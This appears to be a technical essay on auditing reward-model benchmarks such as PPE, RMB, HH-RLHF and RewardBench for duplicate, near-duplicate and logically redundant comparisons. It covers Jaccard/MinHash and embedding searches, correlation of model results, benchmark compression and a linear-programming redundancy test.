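Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, introduced Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), which has two parts with very different amounts of repetition. One part is a set of 16,038 human comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where people type a question, see answers from two anonymous language models and vote for the better one. The team sampled 50,000 comparisons from the site, removed duplicates and unsuitable conversations, and drew the 16,038 from the rest. They count each as a separate prompt. The votes come from 6,120 people,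 about 2.6 each, so one voter's unusual taste can affect several labels.

The other part uses questions with checkable answers from five existing benchmarks, in fields such as mathematics and coding. Four language models answered questions from each benchmark, 32 times per question. Frick and colleagues mostly discarded questions that a model got right or wrong more than 90% of the time, which left 2,555 sets of 32 answers. To measure pairwise accuracy, they drew five pairs from each set, each with one right and one wrong answer, for 12,775 comparisons in all. When only four of the 32 answers are right, at least two of the five pairs must share a right answer.

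Frick and colleagues describe the 2,555 sets as 2,555 prompts, but the sets contain fewer distinct questions. Each language model got its own random draw of questions, so two models could answer the same one. The coding benchmark MBPP Plus has fewer than 400 problems but supplies more than 500 of the sets, so over a hundred sets must repeat a problem that another model also answered.

Each question has 32 answers so that the test imitates best-of-N sampling and shows how the quality of the winning answer changes as the reward model chooses from a larger pool. The five pairs are a supplement that takes less computation, mainly for language-model judges that can't easily compare 32 answers at once. An auditor would treat the results on these pairs as five results about the same question.

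PPE also tests the length cue with a baseline named NaiveVerbosityModel, which presumably just prefers longer answers. It averages 46% across the five benchmarks, so length is of little use overall. On MBPP Plus, however, it scores 31%, so reversing its choices would get about 69% of the coding comparisons right without any analysis of the code.

For *RMB*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2025) took requests that real users had sent to chatbots and filtered them so that few were similar in meaning. Twelve language models answered each request, GPT-4 scored the answers on a five-point scale, and the team formed comparisons from answers with different scores. They report over 18,000 comparisons from 3,197 prompts, although their detailed tables add up to 17,131 from 3,155. Either way, there are between five and six comparisons per prompt. Repetition in RMB therefore comes mostly from several comparisons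 sharing one prompt, and a search for similar prompts would find little of it.

The number of comparisons per prompt also varies by topic. In the harmlessness tests, prompts about weapons of mass destruction and similar dangers have 8.4 comparisons each on average, while prompts about sexual content have 5.5. A weapons prompt therefore counts about one and a half times as much toward harmlessness accuracy as a sexual content prompt.

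Mistakes in GPT-4's marks get repeated as well. If it gives a poor answer full marks, every comparison that lists that answer as the chosen one has the wrong label. On a sample of 200 comparisons, human annotators agreed with GPT-4's choice 75.4% of the time for helpfulness and 78.0% for harmlessness. Some of the disagreement is surely a matter of taste, but some is probably error repeated in this way.

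### HH-RLHF: several turns of one conversation

Repetition is less visible in HH-RLHF, the Anthropic collection on which OpenAssistant's model scored 69.25%. Each comparison consists of a conversation so far and two possible next replies. Crowdworkers chose between two replies at each turn, so one conversation could supply several comparisons, typically about four according to Anthropic. If someone asks for a curry recipe, then how to make it milder, then what to serve with it, the prompt of the third comparison contains the first two exchanges in full.

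HH-RLHF often includes several comparisons from the same conversation, which a search for identical prompts doesn't reveal. *RLHF Workflow* (2024) lists 115,092 prompts for 115,396 comparisons in its copy of the dataset, so only about 300 comparisons repeat an entire prompt. But this count treats two turns of the same conversation as two prompts. If the official test split, with about 8,550 comparisons, averages four per conversation, it contains only about 2,100 conversations. Turns are probably much less correlated than rewordings of one question, because each turn has a new request and new replies.

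When comparisons share an opening, splitting them at random can also put turns from one conversation in both the validation and test sets. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023) split the official test comparisons this way, with two thirds for validation and one third for testing. Splitting by conversation would keep those turns together.

*Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (2024) compared the chosen and rejected replies in four preference datasets and found many more closely matching pairs in HH-RLHF than in the other three. An auditor should keep this kind of similarity separate from repeated comparisons, because two similar replies make a comparison hard to judge but don't make it a repeat of another one.

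The cleaned version, CHH-RLHF, keeps the shared openings. In *Elephant in the Room*, Liu, Yi and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 choose the better reply in each comparison four times, and removed the comparisons they considered faulty. Their figures for the four test subsets are as follows.

| Reason for removal | Comparisons removed |
|---|---|
| Toxic chosen reply | 946 |
| GPT-4's four choices split evenly ("vague") | 352 |
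| Identical replies ("repetitive") | 36 |
| Empty reply | 11 |
| **Total, out of 8,528** | **1,345** |

A comparison is labeled "repetitive" when its chosen and rejected replies are the same, not when it duplicates another comparison. These comparisons are worth removing because a reward model gives identical replies equal scores, and a tie doesn't count as a win. One subset had 32 of them among 2,746 comparisons, so no reward model could score above 98.8% on it.

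The cleaning may have introduced a new dependence. In 2,330 of the 7,183 remaining comparisons, GPT-4 preferred the reply that the crowdworker had rejected. If its choice replaced the original label, as the description suggests, about a third of the labels now reflect one model's preferences instead of those of many people.

### Borrowed prompts and new ones

Test sets also repeat one another. RM-Bench and RewardBench both draw on HumanEvalPack, three collections of safety prompts, and AlpacaEval, which supplies most of RM-Bench's chat prompts. Both also take mathematics problems from the MATH benchmark, as does PPE. A good result on RM-Bench therefore confirms a good result on RewardBench less strongly than it seems to, even though most of the answers are different. RewardBench also reuses an older test set, since its Prior Sets include 6,192 comparisons from the test part of HH-RLHF.

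Malik and colleagues drew about 70% of RewardBench 2's 1,865 prompts from previously unreleased messages by real users. Most of the others are safety prompts from an existing collection, and the team wrote 102 themselves. They also checked the prompts against twenty common benchmarks to rule out overlap.

Outside the small Ties section, Malik and colleagues record one result per prompt, which avoids repetition within a prompt. Each of these 1,763 prompts has one right answer and three wrong ones, and the reward model succeeds only if it scores the right answer above all three. Splitting the prompts into pairwise comparisons would have produced 5,289 results and counted each right answer three times. The Ties section uses a separate score for questions with several right answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow."

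Different prompts can still have wrong answers that were produced the same way. In the Focus section, which has 495 prompts, a language model slightly rewrote each prompt, and answers to the rewritten version served as wrong answers to the original. If these answers share a telltale feature, it could determine the score for the whole section, which is a sixth of the final score. Because all six sections have equal weight, each of the 160 prompts on following precise instructions counts about three times as much as a Focus prompt.

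### Chatbot Arena: almost no repetition

A large collection of comparisons is not necessarily redundant. In *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, Lee (2026) studied how many votes it takes to tell which of two language models people prefer. Correlated votes would have distorted the calculation, so Lee checked the Chatbot Arena data for them.

Lee excluded ties, took the 34 pairs of models with at least 200 remaining votes each, and grouped the votes by model pair and prompt. More than 99.9% of the groups contained a single vote, and only one group in the whole dataset contained two. Lee then kept only the first vote from each group and recalculated each pair's margin, which is how far one model's share of the votes was from 50%. The median change was zero and the largest was 0.00073, less than a tenth of a percentage point. Standard errors that allow for clustering were practically the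 same as ordinary ones. The median ratio between their variances was 1.000, and 99% of the ratios were below 1.001.

Visitors to the website type their own questions, and each question normally goes to one pair of models. MT-Bench, which Lee uses for contrast, has a fixed list of questions and several human judgments on each.

Lee's result may not hold for every test set made from Arena votes. Lee identified prompts by the website's question number, so the same riddle typed by two visitors would presumably count as two prompts. A prompt that came up again with different models would also be grouped separately. This grouping is right for Lee's purpose because each margin concerns one pair of models. An auditor who pools votes across all pairs to test a reward model also needs to compare the text of the prompts. Frick and colleagues removed duplicates before building PPE.

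In the table below, "at most" marks upper limits that follow from how the builders drew their prompts.

| Test set | Comparisons | Distinct prompts or problems | Source of repetition |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 2,985 | at most 2,140 | coding problems in six languages; reused MT-Bench questions |
| RM-Bench | 11,943 | at most 1,263 | nine style pairings per prompt (deliberate); coding problems in several languages |
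| PPE, human votes | 16,038 | about 16,038 | several votes per person |
| PPE, checkable answers | 12,775 | fewer than 2,450 | five pairs from 32 answers (deliberate); questions that several models answered |
| RMB | 17,131 by its tables, over 18,000 by its text | 3,155 or 3,197 | five to six comparisons per prompt |
| HH-RLHF, test part | about 8,550 | perhaps 2,100 conversations | several turns of one conversation |
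| CHH-RLHF, four test subsets | 7,183 | no published count of conversations | several turns of one conversation |
| RewardBench 2 | 1,865 prompts with one result each, apart from Ties | 1,865 | shared methods of making wrong answers |
| Arena votes in Lee's study | at least 200 for each of 34 model pairs | nearly one per vote within each pair | almost none |

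## Finding near-duplicates from the text and from model answers

The builders' descriptions explain most of the repetition listed above. But an auditor often has only the file, and even a careful description can miss accidental copies. To find copies, the auditor can compare the texts of the comparisons, and can also run many reward models on them and look for comparisons that the same models get right.

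The text search has four steps and is similar to a published procedure called SMART filtering. *Improving Model Evaluation using SMART Filtering of Benchmark Datasets* (Gupta, Ross and colleagues, 2024) used that procedure to trim three multiple-choice tests of language models, removing exact copies first, then questions that were easy, probably leaked or too similar to others.

### Step 1: exact copies

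The auditor first normalises the text by removing differences that don't matter, such as those in spacing, capitalisation and quotation mark style. Which differences matter depends on the test set. Indentation can change what a Python program does, and RM-Bench varies Markdown formatting on purpose. It is safest to keep the original text with the normalised version and to leave code almost untouched.

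Next, the auditor groups the comparisons by identical prompt, by identical chosen answer, by identical rejected answer and by all three together. Sorting the two answers in each comparison alphabetically and grouping again also catches copies with reversed labels. In a set of conversations like HH-RLHF, grouping by the opening message brings together turns of the same conversation. If the file keeps the problem numbers from an older dataset, grouping by those numbers is better than any text search. For example, the HumanEvalPack numbers would link all six programming-language versions of a problem.

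When a comparison and its copy have opposite labels, a reward model that gives the two answers different scores gets exactly one of the comparisons right, whichever answer it scores higher, so the pair contains no information about the model. If 100 of 1,000 comparisons are in such pairs, no reward model can score above 95%, and one that gets 90% of the others right scores 86%. Deleting one copy would leave an arbitrary label in the test, so the auditor should set both aside or have someone judge them again.

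Reversed copies are presumably most common where the two answers barely differ. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) rescored preference data with an independent reward model, which sometimes scored the rejected answer above the chosen one. The paper suggests this may be because some of the original choices were arbitrary or between near-identical answers.

### Step 2: shared word sequences

An n-gram is a sequence of n consecutive words. To compare two texts, the auditor lists the distinct n-grams in each and calculates the Jaccard index, which is the number they share divided by the number that appear in either:

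$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}.$$

The index is 1 for identical lists and 0 for lists with nothing in common. The table compares the three-word sequences in three prompts with the six in "write a Python function that reverses a string".

| Other prompt | Shared sequences | Distinct sequences in total | Jaccard index | Same problem? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| write a short Python function that reverses a string | 4 | 9 | 0.44 | yes |
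| write a Python function that reverses a list | 5 | 7 | 0.71 | no |
| how do I turn text backwards in Python | 0 | 12 | 0 | yes |

The highest index belongs to a different problem written to the same template, and the paraphrase gets zero, so no threshold would sort these three correctly. The index misses translations for the same reason it misses paraphrases. *CleanScore* (Opoku and Banahene, 2026) cites a 2023 experiment in which reworded and translated test questions got past n-gram filters.

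Longer texts have the opposite problem. Adding one word in the middle of a 200-word answer leaves 196 of 201 sequences in common, for an index of 0.98. Such a high index is fine if the added word is "short", but the right and wrong answers about Schrödinger's cat in RM-Bench also differ by a single term. Two comparisons with the same good answer and different one-word errors would look like copies, although a reward model might rank the good answer higher in only one of them.

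With a few thousand comparisons, a computer can calculate the index for every pair directly. RewardBench's 2,985 comparisons form about 4.5 million pairs. The 160,800 comparisons in *SEAL* form 12.9 billion, and at that size auditors use a shortcut called MinHash. It assigns a pseudo-random number to every word sequence and keeps only the smallest number for each text.

The first row of the table shows why this works. The two prompts have nine distinct sequences between them, and each is equally likely to get the smallest number. Both prompts keep the same number exactly when one of the four shared sequences gets the smallest, so the chance of a match is 4/9, which is the Jaccard index. Repeating this with 128 different numberings gives each text a signature of 128 numbers. The share of positions where two signatures agree estimates the index to within about 0.09.

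The computer doesn't have to compare every pair of signatures either. It can cut each signature into 32 bands of four numbers and compare only texts that agree on at least one whole band. Two texts with index $J$ pass this test with probability $1-(1-J^4)^{32}$, which is nearly 100% at an index of 0.8, 72% at 0.44 and 5% at 0.2.

### Step 3: paraphrases

An embedding model turns a text into a list of numbers, called its embedding. Texts with similar meanings get embeddings that point in similar directions. Cosine similarity measures how close the directions are, with 1 for the same direction and values near 0 for unrelated texts. The question about turning text backwards should have a high cosine similarity to the string-reversal prompt, although they share no three-word sequence.

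Gupta and colleagues embedded each question together with its answer options. They flagged 12.57% of ARC, a set of school science questions, and 8.90% of CommonsenseQA as too similar to other questions. For MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, they report 3.31% in a table but 4.56% in the text. The choice of embedding model made little difference, since two others agreed with theirs on about 89% of the matches.

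Embeddings capture the topic of a text better than its truth. "Water boils at 100 °C at sea level" and "water boils at 90 °C at sea level" are likely to get almost the same embedding, even though the difference between them is what the comparison tests. An embedding model trained mainly on English may also fail to match a text with its translation. Many embedding models cut off long inputs, so two long answers that differ only near the end can get identical embeddings.

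### Why the whole comparison has to match

Searching by prompt alone misses some duplicates and wrongly flags other comparisons as duplicates. For example, two comparisons might share a prompt asking how long to boil an egg. In the first, the chosen answer gives ten minutes and the rejected answer gives forty. In the second, both answers give ten minutes, but the rejected one is rude. A reward model could score the correct cooking time higher without penalizing rudeness, so the second comparison tests something new.

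Different prompts can also test the same distinction. Suppose one prompt asks how to pick a lock and another asks how to hot-wire a car. If the chosen answer to both is "I'm sorry, I can't help with that" and the rejected answers give instructions, a reward model with a general preference for refusals gets both right. Searching for duplicates among the chosen answers would find this overlap, but searching only the prompts would miss it.

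The auditor can handle both cases by calculating separate similarities for the prompts, the chosen answers and the rejected answers. Two comparisons are likely to be near-duplicates only if all three similarities are high, and deduplicated accuracy should count such a pair once. If only the prompts match, the two comparisons are distinct, but they still belong in one cluster when the auditor calculates the margin of error. If only the chosen answers match, the builders may have reused a stock reply.

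Embedding the whole comparison as a single text is quicker, but a long answer can then outweigh a short prompt in the embedding. In *Coresets Before Score Sets*, Yao, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) similarly embed each prompt in an ordinary benchmark together with its correct answer, or with the tests or constraints used to check answers.

### Step 4: clusters, thresholds and reading by hand

The simplest way to form clusters is to link every matching pair and put all items connected, directly or through others, into one cluster. Because weak matches can form chains, this rule can group questions that have almost nothing in common. For example, a question about boiling water matches one about boiling water on a mountain, which matches one about pressure cookers, which matches one about preserving jam.

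Even a search with a low error rate can wrongly join many comparisons into one cluster, because there are so many pairs. If a search wrongly links one in 10,000 of RewardBench's 4.5 million pairs, it makes about 450 false links, which mostly form clusters of two or three comparisons. At one in 1,000, it makes about 4,500 false links, which would join roughly 94% of the comparisons into a single cluster if they were scattered at random.

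Removing items in sequence doesn't solve the problem. *Rethinking LLM Evaluation* goes through a test in order and drops each item that closely matches an earlier one. Its formula counts matches to items already dropped, so a long chain can shrink to its first member. Under a stricter rule, a comparison joins a cluster only if it matches every comparison already there. This splits some genuine clusters, so it makes sense to apply both rules and read the clusters on which they disagree.

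Reading a sample is also the best way to choose a threshold. The auditor sorts candidate pairs into bands by similarity, reads a few dozen from each band and sets the threshold where true copies stop being the majority. Gupta and colleagues automate this choice by using the first peak in the distribution of distances between questions, but in a test with no copies, that peak may be the usual distance between unrelated questions. A threshold from another test set is no more reliable, since prompts that follow a template are all fairly similar even when they aren't copies.

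When Gupta and colleagues read 100 of the questions their filter had removed as too similar, 93 were similar, 5 were borderline and 2 were not similar. That is a good result, but it measures only false matches. To estimate how many copies a search misses, an auditor can reword or translate 100 comparisons, add the new versions to the file and count how many the search finds. The auditor can also calculate deduplicated accuracy with a strict and a loose threshold. If the results are close, the exact threshold doesn't matter.

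Two items with the same meaning may still differ in difficulty. Opoku and Banahene cite a reanalysis of HellaSwag, a test in which language models choose the most plausible continuation of a text. In the reanalysis, models with no known exposure to the test scored about 21 points higher on the original items than on paraphrases. Determining whether two wordings behave like one question for a reward model also requires comparing its results on both.

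### Checking the matches against model answers

For this check, the auditor runs many reward models on the test set and makes a table with a row for each model and a column for each comparison. Each cell contains 1 for a win or 0 for a loss. Near-duplicates should have almost identical columns.

Suppose that, of 20 reward models, 12 get both of two comparisons right, 5 get both wrong, 2 get only the first right and 1 gets only the second right. The columns agree for 17 of the 20 models, or 85%. That sounds high, but two unrelated comparisons that 90% of models get right would agree 82% of the time anyway. The correlation between the columns allows for this:

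$$\phi = \frac{n_{11}n_{00} - n_{10}n_{01}}{\sqrt{(n_{11}+n_{10})(n_{01}+n_{00})(n_{11}+n_{01})(n_{10}+n_{00})}} = \frac{12\times 5 - 2\times 1}{\sqrt{14\times 6\times 13\times 7}} \approx 0.66.$$

Here $n_{11}$ is the number of models that get both comparisons right, $n_{00}$ the number that get both wrong, $n_{10}$ the number that get only the first right, and $n_{01}$ the number that get only the second right. Even for unrelated comparisons, $\phi$ is usually somewhat above zero, because better reward models tend to do better on all kinds of comparisons. The auditor therefore needs a baseline, such as the average $\phi$ of random pairs of comparisons of similar difficulty in the same subject.

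| | Same models right and wrong | Different models right and wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Texts match** | near-duplicates | wording or a small difference in the answers matters |
| **Texts don't match** | shared cue, shared skill or coincidence | distinct comparisons |

Chance matches are a serious problem when there are few models. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Learning More from Less* that distinct questions become indistinguishable in such a table when it covers only about ten models. Ten models can produce only 1,024 different columns of right and wrong answers, while MMLU-Pro, one of their tests, has 12,032 questions. If the results in a table for RewardBench were coin flips, about 4,300 pairs of its comparisons would match perfectly with ten models, and probably none would with thirty. However, thirty versions of the same base model are much less useful than thirty unrelated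 models.

*Rethinking LLM Evaluation* drops items whose results match even if their text differs, which is reasonable for making a test cheaper to run. In an audit, matching results alone should only prompt a closer look at the items.

### How small a subset reproduces the ranking

The same table can show how many comparisons the test needs to rank the models. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Redundancy Principles for MLLMs Benchmarks*, define a measure for this. (An MLLM is a language model that also handles other kinds of input, here images.) They rank the models on the full test, draw a random A% of the items, rank the models again on those and calculate the correlation between the two rankings. They do this 100 times and take the average:

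$$\bar c(A\%) = \frac{1}{100}\sum_{t=1}^{100} \operatorname{corr}\big(R_{A\%,\,t},\,R_{\text{full}}\big).$$

They treat rankings with a correlation above 0.95 as nearly identical. By that standard, at least half the items were redundant in most of the 18 benchmarks they studied. Ranking the 50 best models took more items than ranking the 50 worst, and for the best models, RealWorldQA needed nearly 80% of its items. Predicting scores was much harder than predicting ranks. $R^2$, their measure of how well a subset predicts scores, passed 0.95 only with more than 90% of the items.

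Results from Ling, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Random Is Almost Enough?*, help to explain why scores need more items than ranks. Language models tend to fail on the same items, so a subset that happens to be hard lowers all their scores together and leaves their order much the same. If $k$ of $N$ items are drawn at random, the average score of $M$ models shifts with a standard deviation of

$$s = \sqrt{\frac{N-k}{k(N-1)}}\;\sigma\,\sqrt{q + \frac{1-q}{M}},$$

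where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of a single model's results across items and $q$ is the average correlation between two models' results. With 100 of 1,000 items, 75% accuracy and $q = 0.3$, the shift is 4.1 points for one model. It falls to about 2.3 points for a very large group of models, and adding more models can't reduce it any further.

In benchmark compression, researchers use this redundancy to make testing cheaper. *Are We Testing Too Much?* (Ling, Lin and colleagues, 2026), a review of 119 papers, cites evidence that fewer than 20% of the items in widely used tests such as MMLU give nearly the same results as the full test. *Rethinking LLM Evaluation* removes similar items, then uses a search algorithm to find the subset that best predicts the full scores. On HellaSwag, about 400 of the roughly 10,000 items kept every model within 5% of its original rank, and about 50 items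 did so for 95% of the models.

Careful selection often improves only slightly on simple random sampling. Zhang, Hu and colleagues used the internal states of ten language models to pick 50 of the 1,319 problems in GSM8K, a test of school mathematics. The ranking from those 50 problems had a correlation of 0.938 with the ranking from the full set, compared with 0.917 for 50 random problems. Across 44 text benchmarks, scores on a random tenth of the items differed from the full scores by 3.17 points on average. Ling, Zhong and colleagues reduced this error to 2.67 points by drawing 128 random subsets and keeping the one that best matched the average results of five models on a larger pool of items.

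These averages hide mistakes in ranking models with similar scores. In *How Reliable is Language Model Micro-Benchmarking?*, Yauney, Warraich and Swayamdipta (2025) measured how far apart two models' scores must be for a small subset to rank them correctly at least 80% of the time. With ten questions from MMLU-Pro, no method met this standard for models less than 3.5 points apart. With 25 questions, about half of the comparisons among 32 models of similar size were too close to be reliable. By about 250 questions, random sampling was about as good as the specialised methods.

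Yao and colleagues selected 70 to 200 prompts from more than 61,000 in 35 benchmarks, using only embeddings of the text. Across 18 leading language models, this method preserved the scores better than twelve alternatives. But they warn that a subset can reproduce the overall score almost perfectly while giving the wrong score for every capability, because errors in different capabilities can cancel out. They therefore also measure the error in each one.

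### What a successful subset proves

A random sample of a test set can reproduce the full set's ranking even when every item is unique, just as a poll of a thousand people can predict an election without the other voters being copies of them. So if half of a test set gives the same ranking as the whole, that doesn't show that the set is full of copies.

A simple calculation shows how large this effect is. Suppose 1,000 comparisons include no copies, and a group of reward models averages 75% on them, with each model making its mistakes independently of the others. If $\tau$ is the standard deviation of the models' full scores, the correlation between their scores on $k$ random comparisons and on the full set is about

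$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1+v/\tau^2}}, \qquad v = \frac{0.75\times 0.25}{k}\left(1-\frac{k}{1000}\right).$$

When the models' scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, about 150 comparisons are enough for a correlation of 0.95, and 85% of the set looks redundant. With a standard deviation of 2 points, it takes about 810 comparisons, and only 19% of the set looks redundant. The comparisons are the same in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from how far apart the models' scores are. This could also explain some of the gap in redundancy between the best and worst models in *Redundancy Principles for MLLMs Benchmarks*. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues attribute that gap to the more varied strengths of good models, but a narrower spread of scores among those models would have the same effect. They acknowledge that their measure changes with the choice of models.

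A subset that reproduces the original score also does not show that the score is inflated. In the earlier example of 640 distinct questions, accuracy was 76.4% after deduplication and 84.2% on the raw test set. A perfect compression of that test set would also give 84.2%, because compression aims to reproduce the original score, including any error. Ling, Lin and colleagues distinguish compression from benchmark repair, which changes what the score should be, and an audit for near-duplicates is closer to repair.

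Model rankings can stay nearly the same even when scores change a lot. SMART filtering removed 69% of ARC, mostly because seven strong language models all answered those questions correctly and with high confidence. The rankings of 29 models before and after filtering had a correlation of 0.951. Among the models whose scores Gupta and colleagues list, the best fell from 93.9% to 83.0% and the worst from 73.8% to 53.1%. The scores fell because most of the removed questions were easy, not because copies had inflated the original scores.

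Test items that are redundant for one group of models may not be redundant for the next. Ling, Zhong and colleagues tested methods that choose items using the results of older models. On newer models, two of the better methods missed the full-test scores by an average of 2.27 and 2.15 points, compared with 2.01 for random sampling. All these studies tested language models or models that also handle images, so the savings for reward models could be larger or smaller.

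Comparisons that every reward model gets right are the easiest to discard by mistake. They add the same amount to every score, so removing them can't change the ranking, and $\phi$ isn't defined for them because their columns never vary. But some may be there to catch a rare and serious failure, such as preferring an answer with a dangerous drug dose, and a future reward model may fail them even though all the current ones pass. Gupta and colleagues kept a random tenth of their easy questions for a similar reason.

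Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, found that language models with indistinguishable accuracy on standard benchmarks can fail at substantially different rates, and that a small share of inputs caused most of the failures. A model that is right 99.9% of the time fails a hundred times as often as one that is right 99.999% of the time, but both would probably get a perfect score on 200 comparisons. A perfect score on 200 independent comparisons is consistent with a failure rate of up to about 1.5%. An auditor should therefore keep comparisons that every model passes, unless the text shows that they are copies, and report any failures on them separately.

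## Finding comparisons that follow from others

A search for similar texts can miss comparisons that follow from others. To find those, the auditor has to work out how the comparisons are logically related. Rankings are the simplest case.

### Neighbours in a ranking

If a reward model correctly orders the $K-1$ pairs of neighbours in a ranking of $K$ answers, it must correctly order all $K(K-1)/2$ pairs, as in the wedding toast example.

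Suppose the labels rank four answers A, B, C, D, and a reward model ranks them B, A, C, D. Of the three comparisons between neighbouring answers, the model gets A against B wrong and the other two right, so it scores 67%. It also gets all three comparisons between answers further apart right, so it scores 83% on the full set of six. With nine answers, swapping only the top two would lower the score by 12.5 points on the neighbouring comparisons and by 2.8 points on all 36.

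That seems to be a reason to keep only the neighbours, but other mistakes have the opposite effect.

| Reward model's order | Neighbouring comparisons won | All comparisons won |
|---|---|---|
| B, A, C, D | 2 of 3 (67%) | 5 of 6 (83%) |
| D, A, B, C | 2 of 3 (67%) | 3 of 6 (50%) |
| C, D, A, B | 2 of 3 (67%) | 2 of 6 (33%) |

The model in the bottom row ranks the two worst answers above the two best, yet it gets the same score on neighbouring comparisons as a model that only swaps the top two. So the other comparisons are redundant only for checking whether a reward model has the whole order right. If the model gets a neighbouring comparison wrong, the others help show how serious the mistake is.

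Comparisons among the same answers still don't count as independent trials. For a reward model that scores $K$ answers at random, a standard formula for rank correlation gives a design effect of $(2K+5)/9$. The 36 comparisons from nine answers are then equivalent to about 14 independent ones, and the six from four answers are equivalent to about four.

Neighbouring comparisons behave differently. If B's score happens to be high, the model gets A against B wrong but is helped to get B against C right, so the errors partly cancel. With nine answers and random scores, accuracy has a standard deviation of 11.4 points on the eight neighbouring comparisons and 13.3 points on all 36, so adding the other 28 makes this model's score less stable. Real reward models don't score at random, so an auditor should estimate the design effect from those models' results.

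### Looking for chains

Test sets often store comparisons without the rankings they came from. An auditor can recover the structure by drawing, for each prompt, an arrow from every chosen answer to the answer it beat. A comparison follows from others if a path of other arrows also leads from its chosen answer to its rejected one. If a path leads from an answer back to itself, the labels contradict one another. This search works for any reward model that gives each answer one number.

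A chain needs an answer that is chosen in one comparison and rejected in another, and many test sets have no such answers. RM-Bench, PPE's questions with checkable answers and most of RewardBench 2 only pair good answers with bad ones. RMB might contain chains, because GPT-4's marks on a five-point scale allow for answers between good and bad.

Even without chains, results for the same prompt limit one another. Take two good answers, G and H, and two bad ones, P and Q. If a reward model scores G above P and H above Q, it can't also score Q above G and P above H, because each answer would then have to score higher than itself. For the nine pairings of an RM-Bench prompt, restrictions like this leave only 230 of the 512 conceivable patterns of wins and losses. So a test set's margin of error may still need to allow for clustering even when a search for chains finds nothing to remove.

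### From one prompt to many

Transitivity can't connect comparisons from different prompts. A reward model's scores for two answers about tax law don't determine how it will score two answers about pasta. *Value Alignment Verification* makes such connections possible by adding an assumption about how the reward depends on each answer's properties. The paper is about robots and aims to design a "driver's test", a short set of questions that can show whether any robot's values match a person's.

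Its assumption is that the reward is linear in a list of features, which are measurable properties of whatever the reward applies to. For answers, the features might be correctness and politeness. If $\phi(x,y)$ is the list of feature values for answer $y$ to prompt $x$, and $w$ is a list of weights, then

$$r(x,y) = w\cdot\phi(x,y) = w_1\phi_1(x,y) + \dots + w_n\phi_n(x,y).$$

The feature difference $d$ of a comparison is the chosen answer's features minus the rejected answer's. A reward model with weights $w$ wins the comparison exactly when $w\cdot d > 0$. With two features, the possible weights form a plane, and the weights that satisfy this inequality fill the half of the plane on one side of a line through the origin. With more features, they fill a half-space. The weights that win every comparison lie where all the half-spaces overlap, a region shaped like a wedge or a cone.

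A comparison is redundant if removing its half-space leaves the region of weights that rank every comparison correctly unchanged. If any such weights exist, a comparison is redundant exactly when its feature difference is a sum of the other comparisons' feature differences, each multiplied by zero or a positive number. Transitivity is a special case, because the difference between A and C is the difference between A and B plus the difference between B and C. The sum can also combine comparisons on unrelated topics, such as tax law and pasta, because the same weights apply to both.

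*Value Alignment Verification* finds redundant constraints with linear programming, a standard method for minimising or maximising a weighted sum under linear constraints. For comparison $i$, the calculation can take this form:

$$\min_w\; w\cdot d_i \quad\text{subject to}\quad w\cdot d_j \ge 0 \;\text{ for all } j\neq i, \qquad -1\le w_1,\dots,w_n\le 1.$$

A minimum of zero means that any weights satisfying the other constraints also satisfy this one, so the auditor can remove it. If the minimum is negative, some set of weights satisfies all the others but fails this one, so the auditor must keep it. The limits of −1 and 1 only keep the minimum finite.

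The paper's procedure first removes constraints whose feature differences are zero or point in almost exactly the same direction as another's. It then checks the rest one by one, dropping each redundant constraint before checking the next. If the auditor marked all the redundant constraints first and deleted them together, two identical comparisons would each make the other redundant and both would be deleted.

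### Ten comparisons, two constraints

Suppose a test set has ten comparisons and the features are correctness and politeness. In one comparison, the chosen answer is more correct and equally polite, so the feature difference is (1, 0). In another, it is more polite and equally correct, so the difference is (0, 1). In the other eight, the chosen answer is better on both features, with differences (1, 1), (2, 1) and so on up to (8, 1).

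Each of these eight comparisons follows from the first two, because $(k,1) = k\,(1,0) + (0,1)$. The minimum in the linear programme is therefore zero for (3, 1). The minimum for (0, 1) is −1, at the weights (1, −1), which fail only that comparison. The minimum for (1, 0) is −1/8, at the weights (−1/8, 1), so only (1, 0) and (0, 1) remain.

A reward model with the weights (1, −0.1) rewards correctness and slightly penalizes politeness. It gets (1, 0) right with a margin of 1 and (0, 1) wrong with a margin of −0.1. It gets each of the other eight right with a margin of $k - 0.1$, because the reward for correctness outweighs the penalty for politeness. Its accuracy is 90%, but it fails one of the only two comparisons that don't follow from others. If a system used this reward model to choose among equally correct answers, it would pick the rudest.

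| Weights on correctness and politeness | All ten comparisons | The two that don't follow from others |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0.1) | 100% | 100% |
| (1, −0.1) | 90% | 50% |
| (−0.1, 1) | 90% | 50% |
| (1, −3.5) | 60% | 50% |

The bottom row has the same limitation as the table of rankings. A strong preference for rudeness and a slight one both give 50% on the reduced set, while the full set separates them. *Value Alignment Verification* gives each agent a pass or a fail, which never changes when redundant constraints are removed, but removing comparisons can greatly change pairwise accuracy because it is an average. An auditor should therefore treat accuracy on the reduced set as a separate check, not a corrected score.

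The ten results are also far from independent. The boundaries of the ten half-spaces divide the plane of weights into 20 sectors, so, ignoring ties, a reward model with these two features can produce only 20 of the 1,024 conceivable patterns of wins and losses.

### What passing proves

The guarantee in *Value Alignment Verification* concerns an agent's behaviour. Let $V_R^{\pi}(s)$ be the total reward, by the person's standards, that an agent can expect if it starts in situation $s$ and follows the rule of behaviour $\pi$, with later rewards counting for less. Let $V_R^*(s)$ be the most that any rule could achieve. A rule $\pi'$ is value aligned to within $\epsilon$ if

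$$V_R^*(s) - V_R^{\pi'}(s) \le \epsilon \quad\text{for every } s,$$

and exactly aligned if this holds for $\epsilon = 0$.

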